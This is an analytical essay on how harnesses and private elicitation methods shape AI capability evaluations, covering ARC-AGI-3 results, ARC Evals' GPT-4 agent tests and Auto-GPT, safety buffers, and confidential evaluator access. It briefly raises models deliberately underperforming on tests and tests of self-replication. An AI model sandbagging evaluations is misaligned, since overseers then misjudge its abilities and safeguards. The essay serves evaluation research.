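In September, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses on games it had not released to the public. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes, and for a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management.

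| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator with only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra was far from mastering the games. If a rule had required extra safeguards for any model that scored 80% or more, it would have applied to Astra at every setting in the second column but at none in the first.

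The evaluator might also have chosen a useless safeguard, such as limiting Astra's reasoning effort. In the standard harness, Astra did much better at maximum effort than at low effort, so this limit would have seemed to restrict what it could do. But with the adapter, it scored 96.7% at the setting with no reasoning effort.

The cost figure would also have been misleading, since the best run with the standard harness cost about $26,000 and the best with the adapter about $19,000. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

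### What the gap does not prove

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. OpenAI therefore wasn't hiding a method. ARC Prize had left these features out of its standard harness so that every company's model would face the same minimal conditions. The gap shows how much an evaluator can miss when it lacks a method, whatever the reason.

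The lower score is also valid, and it is the one to compare with Sol's 7.8%, since both came from the standard harness. When OpenAI launched Astra, it gave the score as 99.9%, and many news reports compared that with Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so. Part of the apparent improvement came from the harness, so evaluators who change harnesses between models can overstate progress as well as understate ability.

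The gap would probably be smaller on many other tests, because losing its earlier reasoning seriously hurts a model in a long game but matters little when it answers a single question. A high score on these games also doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI.

A harness can also do some of the work that a test is meant to measure. ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness that let it write and run programs, and Astra built maze solvers and search tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The Provider Adapter gave Astra no such tools, so the score from that harness is a better measure of the model alone. This distinction often matters less in a safety evaluation, because someone who misuses a model can also give it tools.

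OpenAI had a good reason to correct Sol's score, because it made the model look bad at simple games. If the test had measured help with building a weapon, a low score would have made the model easier to release, and no customer would have complained. OpenAI says it had found this kind of mistake in public benchmarks before. Outsiders can't rely on developers to report such mistakes when the correct score would be unwelcome.

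### Did evaluators inspire AutoGPT?

Evaluators who publish their elicitation methods may help others build more capable systems. The best-known example involves ARC Evals, which later became METR.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals tested whether the model could gather resources and keep itself running without human help. The testers wrote a small program that let the model plan, run code and see the results. OpenAI mentioned the tests in the safety document it published with GPT-4. About two weeks later, Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, free software that set GPT-4 to work on a goal in a similar loop. A participant in an online discussion suggested that Auto-GPT's developers got the idea from OpenAI's document.

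The same person thought this had probably made a few weeks' difference at most, because others were already building similar things. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) supports this. LangChain, a free tool for linking prompts together, already existed. Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle investor, built a similar agent called BabyAGI after seeing people use ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder".

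Richards said he originally wanted an agent to email him AI news every day, according to a press report excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*. He could still have read OpenAI's document. But Nakajima described himself as mainly an investor rather than a software developer, so the basic design can't have been very hard to think of.

Paul Christiano, who had encouraged ARC Evals' work, also thought people had developed such agents several times independently. He believed several people had likewise found chain-of-thought prompting within two months of GPT-3's release. In his view, it didn't spread then because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method didn't yet work very well. This is compatible with Conjecture's account that only a small circle knew about it for years, since several people may find a method quickly while most researchers go without it.

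Christiano wasn't sure that speeding up agents was harmful anyway. If people neglected them, easy improvements would accumulate, and somebody could make them all at once when models were more dangerous. He guessed that bringing AI progress forward by one day now, through better agents, would give back half a day later. He also guessed that a day of preparation later would be worth about two days now:

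net cost = 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0

But he was sympathetic to estimates that put the time given back anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. If later days keep the same value, the result ranges from a net loss of one day to a net gain of 0.8 days. His "wild guess" was that sharing information about capabilities in general did five to ten times as much good as harm. Nate Soares was less hopeful about what people would do with such information, because he didn't think anyone had a workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities.

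ARC Evals initially published its results without transcripts or details of its agents. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how an outsider wrote a similar agent to repeat the tests. It ran on his laptop, where GPT-4 could enter commands and use a web browser. He left out some of the original arrangements, such as a debit card and an email address, so it wasn't an exact copy. Still, withholding the details of a basic agent seems to have protected very little.

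### What outsiders can rebuild

Companies have rebuilt more powerful harnesses too. According to TNW, Nvidia made one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. Strands Agents, which makes free software for building agents, claims 99.95% with the same model, but it is reporting on its own product and may not have used the same games as the official 30.16% result. If these results are even roughly right, keeping a harness secret won't hold back a company's rivals for long.

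Evaluators can use free software as well, but they can't learn from it how a company trained its model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets too long, so they work well in a harness that does both. An outsider who didn't know this would have to find the right settings by trial and error, and couldn't tell whether a better combination remained.

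Evaluators also can't fine-tune a closed model without the developer's permission. Barnes told Filan that being unable to fine-tune GPT-4 had greatly limited ARC Evals' work on it. The team tried to compensate by hand. GPT-4 was bad at using websites, so a person described pages to it and made the clicks it specified. The testers also corrected some mistakes they expected further training to fix, such as referring to text that wasn't there.

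This kind of elicitation has almost no capabilities spillover, since few customers would pay for a model that needs a person to read websites to it. The testers also got a usable answer, because GPT-4 failed even after they helped it past one difficulty. If the model had been much closer to succeeding, they would have had to decide how much help was fair, and that decision could have changed their conclusion.

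ARC Evals had also forecast how soon the public would get more out of GPT-4 than ARC's testers had. The public found fewer surprising abilities than expected, which suggests that a weak evaluation doesn't always miss much. However, Barnes said GPT-4 had kept improving as OpenAI continued to train it. The larger gains came from this training, which ARC Evals couldn't do.

Fine-tuning might also show that a model can't do a task. Barnes suggested collecting decisions that a long task requires, such as whether to continue with a plan or start again. If a model can't make these decisions even after fine-tuning, it probably can't do the task. In practice, she said, a model fine-tuned on enough examples usually does about as well as people, so this test would rarely provide reassurance. Fine-tuning could become more important if future models deliberately do badly on tests. Barnes considered it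 implausible that the public models of 2024 were doing this.

### How the loss is divided

A company that keeps an elicitation method private can still measure its model accurately. In a hypothetical example, the model scores 75 on a test of dangerous ability when the company uses its private method, and 50 when an outside evaluator tests it without that method. The company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 70. The evaluator reports that the model is 20 points below the limit, while the company knows it is five points above.

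The evaluator can allow for this with a safety buffer, Davidson and colleagues' term for bringing in safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. To allow for 25 hidden points, the safeguards would have to start at 45. But another model that scores 50 might have no hidden ability, and its developer would be paying for safeguards it didn't need. The buffer could be smaller if the evaluator knew the private methods, but some buffer would still be necessary because people will keep finding better methods after release.

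How much the evaluator's error matters depends on who can use the method. If the company builds it into a product, an evaluator can test the product without knowing how it works. If only the company's staff can use it, 50 may be a fair estimate of what customers could get from the model, at least until somebody rebuilds the method, but it would be a poor estimate of what the model could do inside the company.

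This matters for evaluators who worry about AI systems speeding up AI research, which was METR's main concern when Barnes spoke to Filan. A developer is likely to use its best private harness for that research, so an outside test with a weaker harness could understate the risk most for the use that customers and the public can see least.

Private methods also make high scores hard to interpret. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. They complained that OpenAI had given barely any details of an internal test of how often Astra makes things up. Without those details, readers can't tell how much of an improvement came from the model rather than the test conditions.

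### Confidential access

Under a confidentiality agreement, a developer can give an evaluator its harness and let the evaluator fine-tune the model. The evaluator can then measure the model about as well as the developer can, without passing the method to competitors. METR's current access to Anthropic's internal systems may come close to this.

Such access has mostly depended on the developer's goodwill. In 2024 Barnes said that companies had sometimes offered METR early models, fine-tuning or a researcher's help, but that no rule required them to. METR also worked under confidentiality agreements and had to ask permission to publish. More recent disputes over evaluators' reports show that this problem persists. Open Philanthropy expected access to become harder to get as companies tightened their security.

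Another option is for the evaluator to supply the tasks and the developer to run them with its best methods. This keeps the harness secret, but the developer may prepare the model for those particular tasks. Filan and Barnes discussed reducing this problem by splitting the tasks. Out of 50, the developer could use ten to choose its prompts and tools, and the evaluator could keep the other 40 for the test. The ten should differ from the 40 about as much as the 40 differ from the work the model would do in the real world.

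On a test of dangerous ability, though, the developer may prefer a low score, so the evaluator has to judge whether the developer tried hard enough to get a high one. That is difficult without knowing what the developer's best methods can do. An evaluator who has seen the harness could check that the developer used it, so the two arrangements work better together.

Confidential access alone doesn't help people compare companies. If each company's score comes from a different private harness, readers may mistake a better harness for a better model. Evaluators could publish two scores, as ARC Prize now does, one from a common public harness and one from the provider's.

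A company could publish its scores without describing the private method and, as with OpenAI's perplexity figures, competitors couldn't work out how to get the gain from the scores alone. Evaluators without access to the method would learn roughly how much their own harness was missing on that test. They could then choose a better safety buffer, although the figure might be wrong for a different test and a new model would soon make it out of date.
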